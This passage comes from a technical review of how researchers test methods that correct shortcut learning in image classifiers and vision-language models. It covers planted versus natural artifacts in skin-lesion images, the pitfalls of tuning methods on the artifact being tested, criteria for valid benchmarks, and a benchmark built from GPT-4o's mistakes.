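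Kuang and colleagues address this by scrambling the helper's images so that it can't learn shapes. This raised the weakest method from 58.0% to 90.6% on the strong but rare correlation, which is better than ordinary training. An evaluator who had tested only the widespread correlation would have missed the problem.

This objection applies to some planted designs much more than others. In the symmetric 98-to-2 datasets, the magnitude is 1.27 whether the artifact is present or absent, so prevalence is 1. In the asymmetric version, the magnitude exceeds the threshold only when the artifact is present, so prevalence is 0.26. Timestamps on 1% of melanomas affect less than 0.2% of the training set, so they are rarer than either natural correlation above.

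Natural shortcuts aren't always rare, either. In the follicle images that Delzer and Bender used, small size and large size both correlate with the stage of growth, with magnitudes of about 0.20 and 0.30. Prevalence is therefore 1, although the correlation is much weaker than in their planted datasets. Results on other natural data are mixed. Kuang and colleagues report that Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on celebrities' hair colour from 45.6% to 73.1%, but lowered it on MultiNLI from 76.4% to 73.0%.

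The answer to the objection is to plant weaker and rarer artifacts, including none at all, since nothing about planting requires a strong one.

Simplicity is harder to judge because it can make a shortcut both easier and harder to correct. Text in one font is easy to locate and to represent as a single direction, which helps the correction method. But a network also learns it quickly and may rely on it heavily, which makes that reliance harder to remove. Delzer and Bender expected gender to be a weaker shortcut than a watermark because a network has to infer gender from many details, such as beards, makeup and chin shape. Evaluators can plant complex features like gender by choosing which images to include.

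### The evaluator has masks and labels that a practitioner lacks

With a natural shortcut, somebody has to produce the labels first. Bender and colleagues add that the labels may not be enough. Giving more weight to a handful of images doesn't make them more varied, and the groups shrink with every additional shortcut. Two classes and five yes-or-no shortcuts make 64 groups, so 1,000 images would average about 16 per group.

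Testing with perfect labels weakens the evidence from a success much more than the evidence from a failure. A method that fails with them is unlikely to do better with poor ones, so the evaluator can reject it for that kind of artifact. If it succeeds, the result is closer to an upper bound, and a second run with estimated labels or masks shows how much of that performance a practitioner could expect. The band-aid results already reflect some of the effect of imperfect masks, because Pahde and colleagues generated the masks automatically, and RRR was still the best method on the VGG-16.

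### Methods may be tuned to the artifact that judges them

Most correction methods have a setting that evaluators choose separately for each artifact. *Navigating Neural Space* tried penalty strengths from 10⁵ to 5 × 10⁹ for RR-ClArC. On the ResNet-18 with a correlation-based CAV, the strength chosen on validation data for timestamps was 5 × 10⁹. For band-aids, it was at most 5 × 10⁵, the second-lowest value tried, with every type of CAV. Someone who tuned the method on timestamps and applied it to band-aids would have used a penalty at least 10,000 times stronger than the one chosen for band-aids. On the VGG-16, the two values differed only by a factor of five.

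The best layer can also depend on the shortcut. In *Reveal to Revise*, A-ClArC worked best at layer 4 of the ResNet-18 for band-aids and at layer 3 for the text.

Evaluators can measure this effect by choosing the settings on one artifact, such as timestamps, and reporting the result on another, such as rulers. The uncorrected model needs equally careful tuning. Delzer and Bender note that independent benchmark studies have sometimes found ordinary training to match or beat the leading correction methods.

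### Benchmarks disagree about which method is best

The same problem appears when researchers compare whole benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, looked at published results for 22 methods. Deep Feature Reweighting was best on Waterbirds, whose images show birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, but second-worst on NICO++, which contains photographs of objects in varied settings. Scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

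Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is nothing to correct.
- Different correction methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

The last criterion needs a measure of similarity. They use

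K = log [P(worst group | reweighted model) / P(worst group | ordinary model)],

where each probability is the one a model gives to the correct labels of the worst test group. The reweighted model counts examples from small groups more heavily in training, so it gains less from the shortcut. If it explains the worst group much better than the ordinary model does, the shortcut is a major source of difficulty and K is high. Unlike a simple correlation between artifact and label, K also depends on how easily the model can learn each of them. Adding noise to the birds in Waterbirds raised K, and adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it.

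Waterbirds has a K of 1.32 and NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which makes their disagreement less surprising. Shortcuts don't seem to be the main difficulty in NICO++. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, failed all three criteria, and MultiNLI failed the last.

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend computing K and using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest value. In their tests, this gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets. On average, the method chosen this way beat the one with the best average over all benchmarks by about 0.3 points, but trailed the one with the best average over valid benchmarks by about 0.5. Most of that shortfall comes from one dataset, MetaShift, where it lost 7.7 points. Two of the eight datasets are also near-copies of each other, since Bell and colleagues made Citybirds by giving Waterbirds new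 backgrounds. Discarding invalid benchmarks therefore looks like safer advice than choosing the one with the closest K.

Computing K also requires group labels, so it can't help someone who hasn't yet identified the shortcut. K is more useful in planted tests, because an evaluator can vary the artifact until K is close to its value for a known natural shortcut.

### Cutting out real artifacts and pasting them onto other images

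By pasting a real artifact into an image, an evaluator gets something close to a matched pair without having to invent the artifact. Pahde and colleagues cut out the artifacts with automatic masks made from a heatmap of the artifact's CAV, the same kind of mask they gave RRR.

The mask shows where the network responds, which may be only part of a band-aid. A partial cut-out may mislead the network less than a whole band-aid would, in which case the test understates the network's reliance on band-aids. A mask that is too large copies skin or even part of a lesion from the original image. The pasted piece can also cover valid evidence in the new image, as a planted timestamp can.

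Pasted skin markers, which imitate the ink that doctors draw near a lesion, may cover evidence the model needs. They lowered the VGG-16's accuracy by about eight percentage points in both studies. In *Navigating Neural Space*, accuracy stayed at 75% after correction with every type of CAV. In *Reveal to Revise*, RRR cut the share of relevance on the markers from 18.4% to 13.1%, but accuracy rose only from 71.8% to 72.2%. Both methods may have failed to recover the accuracy, even though they are quite different, because most of the loss came from hidden parts of the lesion, which no correction could restore. Another possibility is that both failed to remove a real shortcut.

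As a simple control to help separate these explanations, the evaluator could paste a patch of plain skin with the same shape in the same place. If accuracy falls just as far, the ink isn't the cause. Training a comparison network only on images without markers would be a stronger control, but someone would first have to find every image that shows one.

Natural artifacts also occur together, which a test with one planted artifact can't reproduce. Pahde and colleagues corrected the VGG-16 for skin markers, then band-aids, then rulers. Correcting for skin markers also reduced the relevance on band-aids from 45.5% to 35.0%, perhaps because the network represented the two with related features. After all three corrections, accuracy on images with pasted rulers had risen from 68.7% to 71.8%, and clean accuracy had barely changed.

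### Collecting shortcuts from models' mistakes

Another approach starts from errors that a model has actually made. In 2025, Yang, Lee and colleagues, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, used it to build a benchmark for models that answer questions about images:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading feature might explain, and human reviewers kept 194. In one example, a person holding an umbrella could lead a model to answer that it is raining, although the sun is shining.
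3. For each question, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all of them.
4. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the pictures with the feature.

This left 124 shortcuts, most of them involving objects that often appear together or one object that dominates the picture. The comparison in the last step closely resembles a planted test, but the shortcut comes from a real mistake.

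Some of the 124 may still be due to chance. With ten pictures in each set, a 30-point gap is a difference of three pictures. A model that gets half the pictures right regardless of the feature would show such a gap about 13% of the time. If the errors of three such models were independent, at least one would show one about a third of the time.

The benchmark's scores on the original photographs also need careful reading, because the researchers selected questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o scored 17.3% on them, and none of the 15 models tested exceeded 35.0%, although guessing would give 40.7%. The generated pictures are a fairer test. The best score on them was 50.5%, by o4-mini, which got 83.7% on ordinary questions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

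More recent work indicates that the problem persists in larger models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) examined 194 models that relate images to text. When only size varied, larger models were 2.6% more accurate on ImageNet on average, but their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2% lower. UrbanCars is also a planted test, so it is unclear whether this result carries over to natural shortcuts. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a natural case, in which models report objects that aren't in a picture because those objects usually appear against that background.

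Yang and colleagues also tested whether correcting some shortcuts helps with others. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on generated pictures for most of the shortcuts and tested it on about 25 left out of the fine-tuning. Accuracy on the original photographs for those 25 or so rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. When they mixed ordinary questions into the training data, accuracy was 64.8% on the photographs and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

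These results suggest that the model learned a general skill of looking past misleading features, and that shortcuts had been helping it on ordinary questions. It may instead have learned to distrust the most obvious answer, which would help on a benchmark of misleading pictures but hurt elsewhere. Testing the fine-tuned model on the matching pictures without the misleading feature would help distinguish these explanations. A model that looks at the whole scene should do well on both sets, while one that avoids obvious answers should do worse on the pictures without the feature.

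Collecting mistakes also misses any shortcut that gives the right answer on the available data, as the watermark on the horse pictures did for years. *SPELUNKA* (2026) searches for unexpected associations in vision-language models without specifying a task, so it doesn't need to start from errors. An evaluator could then use matched pictures to test each association it finds.
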